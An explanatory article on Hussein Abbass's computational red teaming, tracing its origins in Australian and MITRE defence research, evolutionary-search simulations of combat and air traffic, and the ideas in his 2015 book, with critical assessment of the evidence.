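# Hussein Abbass's Computational Red Teaming: The Method, the 2015 Book and AI Risk

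## Red teaming, its move into computer simulation, and Abbass's part in it

Computational red teaming (CRT) is the use of models, simulation and search to carry out or support red teaming, in which one group tests a plan or a system by challenging it. Hussein Abbass, a professor at UNSW Canberra, the University of New South Wales campus at the Australian Defence Force Academy, developed it with Australian defence scientists from the mid-2000s and published a book on it in 2015. His UNSW Canberra staff page lists robot swarms, human-machine teaming and trusted autonomy among his interests. More relevant to CRT is his older work on neural networks and evolutionary computation, a family of search methods that imitate natural selection. He has worked on these since 1997, according to his own website. From 2006 to 2010 he also directed the university's Defence & Security Applications Research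 Centre.

### The red side and the blue side

Red teaming took its name from American war games of the Cold War, in which blue stood for the United States and red for the Soviet Union, as Wheeler recounts in *Moving Forward with Computational Red Teaming* (2012), a report for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation (DSTO). Prussian officers were already training with war games in the early 1800s. To play red well, players have to ask what an opponent with different goals, culture and organisation might do, rather than what they themselves would do in the opponent's place.

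The colours no longer refer to the two countries. The red team is now whichever side plays the adversary or challenger, and the blue team is the side whose plan or system is under test. Red need not be an enemy. Wheeler's list of possible red sides includes a virus, arctic frost, radiation, a wildfire, a flood, an unaligned agency and the political context of an operation. Red can also be a colleague who plays devil's advocate and attacks the reasoning behind a plan. Wheeler argues that these cases have challenge in common. They don't all involve role-playing a thinking opponent, since a flood has no intentions to guess. He therefore defines red teaming as critical analysis by an independent party, who challenges and contests an argument in order to improve decision-making. This definition separates red teaming from adversarial reasoning, the study of decisions against a thinking opponent.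 It is also broad, since it includes ethical hacking and would include most serious outside reviews.

A red team exercise can show planners a range of possible futures and where their plan could fail, but it cannot predict how a campaign will end. People have traditionally run these exercises by hand. In *Analysis of Key Installation Protection using Computerized Red Teaming*, Ranjeet, Hingston and colleagues (2011) give the usual complaints that such exercises are expensive, slow and limited by what the participants can imagine. Simulation could ease all three problems, provided that the simulated world resembles the real one in the ways that matter to the exercise.

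### The tools: a simple simulation, a search and a score

Most early CRT work used agent-based distillations, which are deliberately simple combat simulations where the outcome emerges from the interaction of many agents following simple rules. One example is MANA, from New Zealand's Defence Technology Agency. An analyst gives each MANA agent a numerical "personality". A value of 100 for enemies makes the agent chase them, and −100 makes it flee. Similar numbers control how close it stays to friends and how much it seeks cover. Such a model leaves out most of what a detailed combat simulation contains, but it is fast enough for a researcher to run tens of thousands of battles.

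An evolutionary algorithm chooses which battles to run. It works on a population of candidate solutions, and in CRT each candidate is typically one complete setting of the red agents' numbers. The algorithm starts with random settings and tries each in the simulation. It then makes new settings from the more successful ones, either by mixing the numbers of two settings or by changing some numbers at random. It tries the new settings and repeats the process until it reaches the analyst's limit on generations.

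"More successful" needs a measure, and that measure is the candidate's fitness, the score by which the algorithm ranks candidates, obtained here by running the simulation. Ranjeet and colleagues give a clear instance. Their red boats try to slip past three blue patrol boats and reach the shore, and the score is

F = p × n² − c + n

where p is the proportion of runs in which red gets through, n is the number of red boats and c is the average number of red boats lost. With five boats, a plan that always works and never costs a boat scores 25 − 0 + 5 = 30, and the search reliably settled close to 30. With two boats the ceiling is 6, and the final scores lay between 5 and 6. Because n is squared, getting ashore counts for far more than saving boats. That is a judgement about what the attacker wants, and the researchers made it before the first simulated boat moved. Luck also enters. The same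 plan can succeed in one run and fail in the next, so they ran every candidate 20 times and averaged.

### Who did it first

In a 2010 paper for DSTO, Abbass and his UNSW colleague Michael Barlow named *Characterizing warfare in red teaming* (Yang, Abbass and Sarker, 2006) as the founding work of the field. They wrote that the collaboration between DSTO and their university had "established the first use of Red Teaming within the computational sciences". Wheeler repeats the attribution without disputing it. The claim may be right, but it is worth checking because Abbass co-wrote the 2006 paper and DSTO, which received the 2010 paper, shared the credit.

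That claim is wrong if taken literally. *Breaking Blue*, by Upton, Johnson and McDonald, had already described a working test of what they called AutoRedTeaming. All three worked for the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation, and they presented the work at a conference in Seattle in June 2004. Ranjeet and colleagues credit Upton and McDonald with first suggesting, in 2003, that an evolutionary algorithm and an agent-based simulation could automate red teaming.

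The MITRE test concerned the defence of a fixed structure. The researchers held the blue side's settings constant, which could represent a number of guards, an arrangement of sensors or a security procedure, and let the algorithm vary the red agents. Each generation had 80 candidate settings for red. The team ran each candidate 50 times and used the mean result as its fitness. Over 25 generations, this came to 100,000 simulated attacks. The algorithm made new candidates by randomly changing old ones and selected survivors through tournaments between candidates. The team wanted to find ways to "break Blue" that human experts could then examine in detailed simulations, war games and drills.

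The paper offers little evidence. Upton and colleagues kept their results for the talk, so the printed text gives no success rate for red and describes no winning attack. It shows that the whole loop could run at a useful scale, but not whether the loop found anything an experienced security officer would have missed. The one finding they printed was that the algorithm had little room to produce new kinds of attack when it could change only the agents' numerical settings. They proposed letting later versions also change the agents' structure, an idea they called Evolvable Simulations.

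The Australian claim still holds up on one reading. In the 2006 paper, Yang and colleagues use "first attempt" to describe their study of how hard the search itself is when chance makes the fitness score unreliable. They do not claim to have invented automated red teaming, and they acknowledge in the abstract that defence had recently been looking at evolutionary methods for the purpose. The MITRE group had built a tool, while the Canberra group asked the more scientific question of when tools of that kind could be expected to work. On the evidence of these papers, the Canberra group has a fair claim to have opened that question. Abbass's publication list also includes a paper with Yang and Sarker on search in simulated combat from 2004, the year of the MITRE test.

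Wheeler credits the 2006 paper with the original use of "computational red teaming", though neither its title nor its abstract contains the phrase. In 2007 a group in Singapore used the name Automated Red Teaming, and others preferred "assisted" or "computerised". Neither the 2006 paper nor the Singapore work was the first to apply evolutionary search to a military problem. Goldberg and Upton (2004), in *Military and Security Applications of Evolutionary Computation (MSAEC-2004) Workshop*, say that people had been doing so almost since the method began.

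Practitioners were slow to adopt computer simulation. Sandia National Laboratories' *Modeling and simulation of Red Teaming* reported in its November 2009 abstract that red teams working on complex systems had rarely simulated the interaction between red and blue on a computer.

### The Australian defence programme

DSTO's own programme began the same year in its Joint Operations Division. The client was the Counter Improvised Explosive Device Task Force, which dealt with the home-made bombs that insurgents used against troops in Afghanistan. The division first conceived of the work as an application of "Asymmetric Business Modelling", and in 2010 it set up a formal CRT initiative under DSTO's corporate research programme.

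DSTO started by asking universities what the field contained, and commissioned four papers, from the University of South Australia, the University of Western Australia, Edith Cowan University and UNSW. The UNSW paper, by Abbass and Barlow, was about CRT against improvised bombs, with a focus on computer games. On 7 June 2010 seventeen academics and DSTO staff met in Canberra to present their work and discuss where to go next. Phil Gowlett of DSTO drew the results together in a 2011 report. By Wheeler's account, Gowlett found a young field "beset by problems of understanding". He concluded that useful models of the bomb threat would depend on the science of social and cognitive modelling, and that analysts would need good search algorithms to get results from them. He recommended a study of the field from first principles, and then a small demonstration model in one well-chosen area.

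Wheeler's report of July 2012, the study from first principles, defines CRT as the science of providing analytic tools that support red teaming and improve its outcome. The tools need not involve a simulation, or even a computer; a database or a program that draws maps would qualify if it helped the red team. In *Computational Red Teaming*, Abbass, Bender and colleagues (2011) define CRT more specifically, as an architecture that combines computational intelligence, which includes search methods such as evolutionary algorithms, with simulations of many agents to understand competition. They also allow a computer to carry out the entire exercise, whereas Wheeler's definition mentions only support. In practice the difference is smaller, since DSTO's initiative was also looking into replacing some or all of the human players.

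Wheeler's case for computation starts from bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's idea that people decide with limited information, limited mental capacity and limited time. A program can examine far more situations than a person could in the same time, and it applies the same measures to all of them. It can turn up behaviour that nobody wrote into the rules, and it keeps a record that analysts can replay. These reasons are sound, but his appeal to objectivity is weaker. He writes that a computer is "entirely objective, within the scope of its original programming", but the qualification undercuts most of the claim, because somebody chose the rules, the options and the score. Wheeler concedes later in the report that the people who design, run and interpret the computation still set its limits. The MITRE team had met the same problem in practice, when their search could not get far beyond the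 settings they had given it.

The report divides the field into three functions: managing information, conducting the exercise, and scrutinising the results. Wheeler acknowledged that nobody had yet tested this framework and recommended trying it on a single task within the division. He also renewed Gowlett's call for a prototype, an executable model with a narrow focus, built by formal engineering methods so that it would use few resources. The preferred subject was again improvised bombs in Afghanistan.

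A month later, in *Future Proofing Computational Red Teaming* (2012), Wheeler set out a design for software that would maintain a central database, draw the displays, configure models and run them. A user would pick units from an order of battle (a chart of the forces available), attach equipment to them, place them on a map and give them behaviour taken from military doctrine. He advised starting with questions about technology, because the properties of a sensor or a weapon can be entered into a model as numbers, whereas the behaviour of soldiers and insurgents is open to interpretation.

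Wheeler illustrated the design with the Australian task force in Afghanistan in 2010. A ministerial review had recommended better-protected vehicles, improved body armour, more working dogs and other measures. Wheeler asked how much these would help the force with tasks such as clearing routes and searching for bomb-makers, a question he says he made up for the example. The software would run the old force and the improved force through the same tasks and compare them. Insurgents might respond to stronger vehicles with larger charges, and to better body armour with armour-piercing rounds, so both sides in the simulation would have to learn from what happened to them.

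Wheeler did not design this part. He listed possible methods, including neural networks, reinforcement learning and evolutionary algorithms, and recommended a separate study to choose between them. He explained that adversarial reasoning had been "less important than the strength of the design". This is an odd priority for a red-teaming tool. Without a red side that adapts, the software would compare two versions of blue against a fixed script. That is a respectable form of analysis, but it leaves out the challenge that Wheeler had put at the centre of red teaming a month before.

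No client had reviewed the design, and the programme still had to choose a real problem, identify the users, try out the interfaces and write a plan for testing the software. Some code existed, since Wheeler cites a 2011 DSTO document on an in-house prototype, the Red Team Model Analytical Engine. He also mentions jSWAT, a war-gaming tool that the Australian Defence Force was already using in army experiments, but in jSWAT people decide the moves and the software helps keep track of them. Neither of his reports records a purchase, plan or field operation that anyone changed because of a CRT result.

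## How simulated opponents search for the weaknesses of a plan

### The search loop

A harbour defence study from Singapore shows the steps of the loop. In *Evolvable Simulations Applied to Automated Red Teaming*, Decraene, Chandramohan and colleagues (2010) used MANA to simulate an anchorage where seven blue patrol vessels protect ten merchant ships from five red boats. They first expressed both sides as numbers. Blue's patrol routes, speeds and weapon ranges were fixed, while each red boat could vary in the points it steered through, how firmly it kept to its route, how readily it attacked and how closely it stayed with the other boats. These choices allow about 10²⁸ different attacks, so nobody could try them all.

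An evolutionary algorithm then ran for 200 generations of 100 attacks each. MANA simulated every attack 30 times, so one full search covered 20,000 attacks and 600,000 battles. The algorithm scored each attack on the average number of merchant ships still afloat and the average number of red boats lost, and searched for attacks that kept both low.

Since red can usually sink more ships by risking more boats, the search returned a range of trade-offs rather than a single best attack. In one attack red lost one boat on average and destroyed about five ships, while in another it lost three and destroyed about eight. Analysts then check whether a damaging attack is a serious threat, which may lead them to correct the model. They also look for a way to repair blue's plan.

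The following notation is not Abbass's, but it states the problem compactly. Let b be blue's plan, r red's attack and w everything that chance decides in a single run. L(b, r, w) is blue's loss in that run, and E is the average over chance. Against a fixed plan b, red seeks the attack that does the most damage on average:

worst case of b = max over r of E[L(b, r, w)]

A real search only approximates this. It estimates the average from a limited number of runs and tries only a tiny share of the possible attacks. The worst attack it finds may be much milder than the worst one available, so a search that finds no weakness does not show that the plan is safe.

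### Letting both sides evolve

Blue's best reply is the plan with the least bad worst case:

min over b of max over r of E[L(b, r, w)]

To solve this directly, an analyst would need to run a complete red search for every plan blue might adopt. Co-evolution approximates the solution with less computation. The algorithm keeps one population of blue plans and one of red attacks, scores the members of each against members of the other, and improves both. Decraene and colleagues point out that people must work out the remedy by hand when a search evolves only red, and that co-evolution automates part of this work. The resulting tactics tend to do moderately well against many opponents but not outstandingly against any one of them, which is a reasonable trade-off because the formula is meant to find robust plans.

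But the two populations can keep adapting to each other in a cycle without either improving. Suppose blue can guard either the north gate or the south gate, and red gets in through the other one. While blue guards the north, the successful red attacks go south. Blue's population then shifts to the south, red's shifts back to the north, and so on. Every fixed plan in this example fails completely against an attack on the unguarded gate. Blue could halve its expected loss by choosing a gate at random each night, but the search will not find this strategy if the analyst has allowed only fixed plans. Researchers often store old opponents and keep testing new candidates against them, so that a plan cannot score well merely because an earlier attack has disappeared from red's population.

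Biologists describe this kind of pressure with the Red Queen hypothesis, which holds that organisms must keep evolving just to hold their place among others that are evolving too. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) applies the idea to competing agents that evolve with the help of large language models, and treats an endless arms race as a better picture of the real world than a search for one fixed optimum. A planner's need is more limited, because the search must eventually stop and produce a plan that people can use.

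*Overcoming Binary Adversarial Optimisation with Competitive Coevolution* gives some mathematical support for evolving both sides. It proves that, on an artificial benchmark called the Diagonal problem, a simple co-evolutionary algorithm gets close to the best solution in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, while the standard one-sided version fails to do so. The proof assumes low mutation rates and many offspring in each generation, and the benchmark, which was designed for proofs, is very different from a simulated battle.

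Hingston and Preuss (2011), in *Red Teaming with Coevolution*, argue that red teaming needs its own kind of co-evolution because analysts want to understand the options open to each side. Their algorithm evolves strong strategies together with dangerous counter-strategies. This is close to the formula above, since a planner would want to see each promising plan next to the attack most likely to ruin it. Hingston and Preuss tested the algorithm on an abstract problem, which it solved well, and on a practical red-teaming scenario, for which they report only "useful insights". *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) describes a search for many different good strategies on both sides of simulated battles. Variety is useful in red teaming because a planner who blocks only the worst attack may leave the second-worst open.

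Abbass and colleagues classified CRT systems in 2011 by how search methods and simulated agents work together. Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning*, who adapted the scheme to robot safety, summarise its five levels:

- CRT0: an agent has a general decision-making model, which does not evolve.
- CRT1: each agent learns from its environment and changes how it makes decisions.
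- CRT2: a team learns and evolves together against an opposing team whose strategy is fixed.
- CRT3: teams evolve while their environment evolves as well.
- CRT4: agents and teams examine themselves in order to find and unlearn their own biases.

The Singapore search roughly fits CRT2, with red as the team that evolves. Co-evolution fits CRT3 if the opponent counts as part of the environment. CRT4 is much more ambitious. In the gate example, a CRT4 system would have to detect that it had searched only fixed plans. Neither the Singapore study nor the Canberra experiments described below attempted anything like that.

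### WISDOM-II: a battle as five networks

Abbass's group built its own combat simulation, the Warfare Intelligent System for Dynamic Optimization of Missions, or WISDOM. The first version, from 2004, resembled MANA. Its agents reacted to whatever was around them, and nobody planned for the group. Yang, Curtis and colleagues (2006), in *WISDOM-II*, describe a redesign around five networks, each of which records one kind of link between agents:

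- The command network runs from a general commander through team and group leaders to the soldiers.
- The vision network records who can see whom.
- The communication network carries reports to headquarters and orders back.
- The information fusion network combines what agents have seen with what others have told them.
- The engagement network records who is firing at whom.

The networks form a loop. The chain of command shapes communication, and vision and communication determine what an agent knows. The agent uses that knowledge to pick its targets. Firing kills agents, which changes the chain of command in the next time step.

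A soldier's movement depends on 13 kinds of influence, such as a healthy enemy in view, a wounded friend reported by radio, or the group leader. The analyst gives each influence a strength between 0 and 1 and one of eight directions. The program adds the influences as vectors, taking distance into account, and the soldier moves one cell in the resulting direction. Only one live agent can occupy a cell. If several try to, priority goes to the current occupant, then a group leader, then a wounded agent on its way to hospital. Each weapon has a power, a range and a damage radius, and the soldier's skill determines the chance of a hit.

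The commander uses a coarser map. For a group with orders to occupy an area, the program compares enemy and friendly firepower in the large squares around it. Depending on two thresholds the analyst chooses, the group advances, stays where it is or moves to the surrounding square with the most favourable ratio. The group leader may misunderstand or ignore the order, again with probabilities the analyst sets.

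The chapter's demonstration puts 50 red soldiers with conventional communications against 11 networked blue agents. Eight blue agents have ordinary weapons, one has a long-range explosive weapon, and two are unarmed scouts whom red cannot see. The forces start in opposite corners and begin fighting around time step 15. Although red outnumbers blue by more than four to one, it suffers much heavier losses. Blue's communication network stays almost unchanged while red's steadily thins out, and from about step 35 the average blue agent has more communication links than the average red one.

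Yang and colleagues take the result as consistent with the importance of communication in combat. The scenario cannot isolate that effect, because blue also had invisible scouts and a better weapon, and red's network may have thinned out because red's soldiers were dying. The researchers also relate red's losses to how much blue knew, and find that individual blue agents' knowledge of friends mattered about as much as their knowledge of enemies, but those correlations use a window of only five time steps. The demonstration is a single run, and the researchers say one cannot generalise from it. It also contains no evolutionary search, so it shows how the simulator works but does not test whether it can find a weakness.

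### When chance misleads the search

The 2006 study by Yang and colleagues examined searches in which the fitness score depends partly on luck. Suppose tactic A really wins 60% of its battles and tactic B wins 50%. With ten runs each, B ties or beats A about 41% of the time, so the algorithm will often keep the wrong tactic. That chance falls to about 26% with 30 runs each, the number used in the Singapore study, 9% with 100 and 2% with 200. The risk of being misled also grows with the number of candidates. If 100 tactics all have a true success rate of 50% and each gets ten runs, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one wins nine or more. An analyst who looked only at the top of the list would think the search had found a better tactic. Running the leading attacks many more times before anyone acts on them reduces this risk.

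Noise is easier to handle if good tactics lie close together. Researchers picture the possible strategies as a fitness landscape, in which each strategy is a place and its score is the height of the ground. A search can climb a smooth hill step by step, but on rugged ground it may get stuck on a minor peak. Yang, Abbass and Sarker repeated the 2006 landscape analysis with WISDOM-II in their 2007 paper *Group Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems* and compared the two analyses. Red followed one of three fixed strategies: head for a goal, attack the enemy, or cluster defensively. Blue's strategy was a list of 18 numbers between −1 and 1. For each red strategy, the researchers took ten random walks of 10,000 steps through blue's possible strategies, changing all 18 numbers slightly at each step. They simulated every step 100 times, which comes to at least ten million battles.

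They used two scores:

F1 = average of (blue's initial health + damage to red − damage to blue)

F2 = F1 ÷ (1 + standard deviation)

An F1 above 200 means that blue inflicted more damage than it took. Against the aggressive red force, most blue strategies scored between 170 and 245, and many were good. Against the defensive and goal-seeking forces, most scored below 200, and the few good strategies lay far apart. The researchers suggest that red agents who always attack lose their coordination, which makes them easier to damage. The aggressive opponent was the easiest for blue, the defensive one harder and the goal-seeking one hardest. The 2006 study had found the same order, and in both studies the shape of the landscape changed with red's strategy. This matters for co-evolution because every change in red changes the landscape that blue searches.

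Yang and colleagues also conclude that the landscapes are rugged and the solutions very unstable, but the evidence for both points is weaker than it looks. They estimate about 2,900 to 3,000 peaks on each 10,000-step walk under F1. A random walk on a smooth slope would produce about 2,500, because the walk wanders up and down, and a list of purely random numbers would produce about 3,300. The count therefore doesn't distinguish real peaks from noise very well. Most F2 scores were below 20, but F2 gives low scores even to fairly stable strategies. A strategy that averages 180 with a standard deviation of 9, just 5% of its average, scores only 18. The scarcity of good strategies against two of the three opponents is better evidence that the search is hard.

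### Delays at Sydney Airport

Abbass's group had a more concrete system to attack in air traffic, with a known airport layout and published data on aircraft performance. In *Discovering Delay Patterns in Arrival Traffic with Dynamic Continuous Descent Approaches* (2011), Alam, Zhao and colleagues looked for conditions that would cause delays at Sydney's domestic terminal. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, partly funded the work. They tested a plan for a new landing procedure. Aircraft usually descend in steps, flying level between them. Under the plan, a computer would give each aircraft its own continuous descent, with the engines near idle for most of the way.

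Two populations evolved against this landing procedure. Each member of the first described the traffic, including the spacing, direction and aircraft types of 100 arriving flights. Each member of the second contained ten ground events, which could restrict or close a runway, taxiway or gate for up to two hours. The simulator combined a traffic pattern with a set of events and measured the average delay on the way to the gate. Longer delays raised the fitness of both, so the co-evolution was cooperative. Both populations played red, while the landing procedure played blue and stayed the same.

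After 100 generations, the most damaging traffic had an average spacing of 52 seconds, within an allowed range of 45 to 90, and the flights came mainly from the south-east. Taxiway C affected the most aircraft and contributed the most delay. Taxiway G and one of the runways were the other main bottlenecks. The aircraft and delay totals cover every generation of the search, so they depend partly on how often the algorithm tried to disrupt each place.

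The study is not reported carefully enough for an airport manager to rely on. Runway 16R is the bottleneck in the results, but 16L is the bottleneck in the abstract and conclusion. The key event is defined as leaving a resource open only to medium-sized aircraft, but the conclusion describes it as closing the resource to them. The model also treats runways 16 and 34 as independent, although they are the same strips used in opposite directions, so snow or debris would normally affect both. The study shows that the search can find combinations that nobody designed by hand, but its specific findings about Sydney need checking.

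Zhao's 2012 doctoral thesis, *On Dynamic Capacity-Demand Balance in the Terminal Area*, which Abbass co-supervised, lets the blue side respond. It uses co-evolution to design airspace that copes better with ground events, and lets an analyst weigh efficiency against collision risk. The same work led to a 2013 article by Zhao, Alam and Abbass on weaknesses in the network of air and ground routes. *Computational Red Teaming for Correction of Traffic Events*, by Amin, Tang and colleagues, extended CRT to real-time studies of human performance.

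### A weakness in the plan or in the model?

The main objection to this work is that a weakness found in simulation may be a flaw in the simulation rather than in the plan. People who build these models accept this difficulty, and Yang and colleagues listed "hard to validate and verify" first among the problems with existing distillations. They responded by displaying the five networks during a run, so that an analyst can see when one collapses and trace what followed. This helps analysts find programming errors and explain results, but a program that works as intended can still be a poor model of war.

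In the Singapore harbour study, the form of attack that appeared best depended on the simulation's time limit and the size of its map. An earlier study of the same scenario had found that red did best with routes of three waypoints. Decraene and colleagues found that the simulation had probably been stopping before the boats could reach a fourth. They raised the limit from 250 time steps to 2,000 and expected more elaborate attacks, perhaps with some boats luring the patrols away. Instead, 137 of the 139 best solutions used a single intermediate waypoint. The researchers suspected that the anchorage was too small to reward anything more complicated, so they enlarged it, doubled the number of merchant ships and left red with one boat. This time only three of the 46 best solutions had a single waypoint, and one route with five let the boat destroy about nine ships and survive 80% of the time.

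Work with WISDOM led to a similar warning. Yang (2007), in *A networked multi-agent combat model*, ran battles in urban terrain with and without strategic planning. The conclusions resembled those of older distillations when planning was left out, but were very different when it was included. Yang concludes that models without group planning "can be misleading". The experiment shows that conclusions depend on this part of the model, but not that WISDOM-II is right, which would require a comparison with real operations or exercises.

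Defence analysts answer that these tools are for exploration. John Hall, an analyst in DSTO's Land Operations Division, made this case in a comment printed with the WISDOM-II chapter. Detailed combat models take so much time and money that studies often rest on a few runs and leave most of the problem unexamined. A fast, simple model can examine far more of the problem and show where a detailed investigation would be worthwhile. Hall adds that the technique was gaining acceptance because its results fit well with how military practitioners see things.

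Hall's main argument is a good answer to false alarms. If analysts treat each discovered attack as a hypothesis and test it in a better model or a field exercise, an unrealistic attack wastes some of their time but does little harm. This works only if someone runs that test, and none of these studies reports one outside a simulation. The argument is a much weaker answer to missed weaknesses, because analysts never see an attack that the model cannot represent and have no reason to look for it. Practitioners' agreement doesn't help much here either, because a red team is supposed to find what practitioners have overlooked.

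## What the 2015 book adds: risk, challenge and a system that shadows real operations

The studies described so far tested plans in advance, in simulations of combat or air traffic. In his 2015 book, also titled *Computational Red Teaming* like the 2011 article, Abbass set out to turn red teaming into a general science for managers as well as computational scientists. He also proposed a computer system that would run alongside a real operation and keep challenging it. Springer presents the book as the first to generalise red teaming outside the military and security. Wheeler had already included floods and wildfires among his red sides, but he was writing for a defence agency about its own problems.

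The book has six chapters. Abbass begins with red teaming as an art, then defines risk and challenge, the two ideas on which he bases the science. The third chapter covers systems that turn large amounts of data into decisions, the fourth offers ways to think about large organisations, the fifth reports three case studies, and the sixth looks ahead. Abbass holds that a new science should be simple, coherent and useful, standards he borrows from Thomas Gilbert, an American psychologist who studied performance at work. Coherence is hard to achieve here because the book combines experimentation, optimisation, simulation, data mining, the psychology of information processing and systems thinking in 218 pages.

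### The eight elements in a practice interview

Abbass divides red teaming into eight elements. The book's examples include job interviews, and a made-up interview can illustrate each element. An applicant asks a friend to play the interviewer, so the applicant's preparation is blue and the friend is red.

- Modelling: the friend works out what the employer needs and what in the applicant's CV might cause concern.
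- Executing the exercise: they hold the interview from start to finish instead of just talking about it.
- Deliberate challenge: the friend chooses questions for a reason. The CV has a two-year gap, so the friend keeps returning to it.
- A risk lens: they judge each mistake by its effect on the objective, a job offer. Forgetting a date costs little, while contradicting the CV could cost the job.
- The space of possibilities: they list the forms the interview could take, such as a panel, a written test or a video call with bad sound.
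- Unconventional behaviour: the friend stays silent for a minute, or asks the applicant to argue for a rival candidate.
- Testing strategies: the applicant tries a short explanation of the gap in one round and a full one in the next.
- Mitigating risk: the applicant keeps the better answer and asks a former manager for a reference that covers the missing years.

The search programs described earlier are good at exploring possibilities, finding unconventional behaviour and testing strategies, but the other elements still depend mostly on people. Much of Abbass's first chapter is therefore about who should be on the team, how long they need to learn a role, and whether they stay in that role and take it seriously.

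Abbass even counts some private thought as red teaming. His example is a manager who has to dismiss a colleague and rehearses the conversation mentally, imagining the replies. This stretches the term a long way, because Wheeler's definition requires an independent party, and someone who rehearses alone can raise only the objections they can already imagine.

### Risk analytics and challenge analytics

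Risk analytics is Abbass's term for analysing how uncertainty affects a system's objectives. The book cites ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management, whose 2009 edition defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Under this definition, describing a risk requires first naming an objective. Fog is a serious risk to an airline that has promised punctual flights, but a much smaller one to a cargo firm with a day to spare. The effect can also be favourable, which fits Abbass's view that red teaming can uncover opportunities as well as vulnerabilities.

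Challenge analytics is the analysis and design of deliberate challenges to a person, technology, concept or plan. It starts from whoever or whatever is being tested and looks for a useful challenge. What counts as useful depends on ability, since a traffic load that teaches a trainee controller a great deal may bore a veteran. Abbass discusses behaviour, skills and competency at length before he turns to challenge.

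In the earlier notation, L(b, r, w) is blue's loss with plan b, challenge r and chance events w. Risk analytics examines how the loss varies with things that blue cannot foresee. Challenge analytics chooses r. The worst-case r may be a poor choice for training or assessment. If everyone fails a test, the result cannot separate good controllers from bad ones, and the same is true if everyone passes. For a pass-or-fail test with pass rate p, the variance of the result is

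p × (1 − p)

which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p is one half. A tester who wants to tell people apart should therefore usually aim for a middling pass rate. A red team that is looking for a fatal flaw should not.

### The Shadow CRT Machine

In Abbass's design, the Shadow CRT Machine follows the operations of a real system so that it can think with the decision makers, challenge threats, and design remedies. It would need current data about the operation, a model that runs faster than real time, a search for what could go wrong, and a way to return advice in time to act on it.

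Amin and colleagues had already combined these parts in 2013 for a much narrower purpose. Researchers who study air traffic controllers often want to see how they handle particular conflicts, defined here as two aircraft within 5 nautical miles and 1,000 feet of altitude of each other. But a good controller may notice a planned conflict early and slow one of the aircraft, so the event that the researchers wanted to study never happens. Forbidding such moves can frustrate the controller. The team's solution was a system that watches the session and steers the traffic back towards the planned conflicts:

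1. The system counts the conflicts and compares the forecast with the researchers' target.
2. If the two differ, it continues the traffic in a fast background simulation and tries out requests that pilots might make. A pilot can ask to climb or descend, arrive earlier or later, avoid bad weather or skip a waypoint.
3. An evolutionary algorithm searches for the requests that bring the conflicts closest to the target.
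4. The people who play pilots and neighbouring controllers receive these requests as advice and put them to the controller as routine business.

The score to minimise is

f = |x₁ − T| + |x₂ − T| + |x₃ − T| + |x₄ − T|

where the x's are the numbers of conflicts in four groups, sorted by the angle at which the aircraft meet, and T is the target for each group. A score of zero means that every group has exactly the right number. The search has five minutes to produce a list of requests. If the score is still above zero, it tries to improve the later part of the list, for up to an hour.

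The team tested the system on four traffic scenarios, each with 60 aircraft and 20 conflicts if nobody intervened. They set it to raise or lower the number of conflicts once or twice in a session. The paper gives targets of 24 and 28 for the increases, and the other targets below assume the same step of four.

| Instruction | Target | Conflicts in the four scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Raise | 24 | 24, 25, 24, 22 |
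| Lower | 16 | 16, 16, 16, 19 |
| Raise twice | 28 | 28, 28, 28, 27 |
| Raise, then lower | 20 | 21, 20, 21, 21 |
| Lower, then raise | 20 | 19, 20, 19, 26 |
| Lower twice | 12 | 14, 15, 13, 19 |

Eighteen of the 24 totals are within one conflict of the target. Amin and colleagues' figures show that the second instruction to lower the total in the fourth scenario left it at 19, although they write that the total moved in the required direction every time. The even split between the four groups was harder to achieve. Seven lists of requests produced it exactly, and the search found three of those within two minutes.

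No human controller took part in these tests. The simulation approved every request instantly, and nobody tried to prevent the new conflicts. The results show that the search can steer simulated traffic fast enough to be useful, but not whether it can keep up with a controller who refuses requests or resolves conflicts early, which is what it was built to do.

A machine that shadowed a live operation could fail in similar ways, with more at stake. A search that takes five minutes would be too slow for a threat that develops in three, and Amin and colleagues advise researchers not to schedule important events near the end of a session. Bad data could also lead the machine to recommend sending aircraft along a closed taxiway, if nobody had recorded the closure. The model may also be wrong. The 2013 simulation gives every aircraft the same rate of climb, so with real traffic it might propose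 a climb that a heavily loaded aircraft could not complete in time. False alarms would be hard to recognise, because once a manager acts on a warning, nobody can see what would have happened otherwise.

### Tools for large organisations

Airspace is fairly easy to model because aircraft follow flight plans and their positions are known. A hospital or a government department is much harder. In the book's fourth chapter, *Thinking Tools for Computational Red Teaming*, Abbass (2015) recommends using scenarios to capture complex but plausible futures, and gives guidelines for designing them. He cites the astronomer Fritz Zwicky's morphological analysis, in which users list the main features of a problem and the forms each can take, then go through the combinations. Suppose a hospital is preparing for a cyberattack and lists four features: the time of day, the system that fails, the state of the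 backups and the reaction of the press. If each has three forms, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Planners can remove those that contradict themselves and choose from the rest. They will probably consider cases that brainstorming would miss, but the combinations will still leave out any feature that nobody listed.

Abbass also separates the physical, cyber, cognitive and social domains in which an organisation operates. Trouble in one can spread to the others. In the hospital, attackers might lock the patient records, which is a cyber effect. Ambulances then have to go elsewhere, doctors begin to doubt the doses on their screens, and patients lose trust in the hospital. Abbass presents two models for managing this complexity, one of which breaks it into building blocks where a team can generate effects. He also describes operations on networks, which can represent a social system. A red team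 could take a network of hospital staff, remove the one nurse who passes news between two wards, and see who no longer hears it.

WISDOM-II used networks in a similar way, but its program recorded every link between its simulated soldiers. In a real hospital, someone has to find out who talks to whom and how much they rely on each other. Without that information, the network can help people discuss the problem but is a weak basis for prediction.

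### The three case studies

The first case study in the book uses CRT to evaluate three conflict-detection algorithms, which warn that two aircraft may come too close. In *An Evolutionary Computational Analysis of Tactical Controller Tool*, Alam, Lokan and colleagues examined EUROCONTROL's system for showing controllers likely conflicts over the next five to eight minutes. Earlier simulation trials had suggested that the system's safety benefits might be limited.

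Besides its three cases, the book cites the Sydney Airport study by Alam and colleagues, which shows in more detail how the group tested air traffic technology. Their program first tried each traffic pattern with a randomly chosen set of ground events, then tried each set of events with the most damaging traffic from that round. This saves computing time but makes the results depend partly on luck, because harmless traffic looks dangerous when it happens to be paired with a severe closure.

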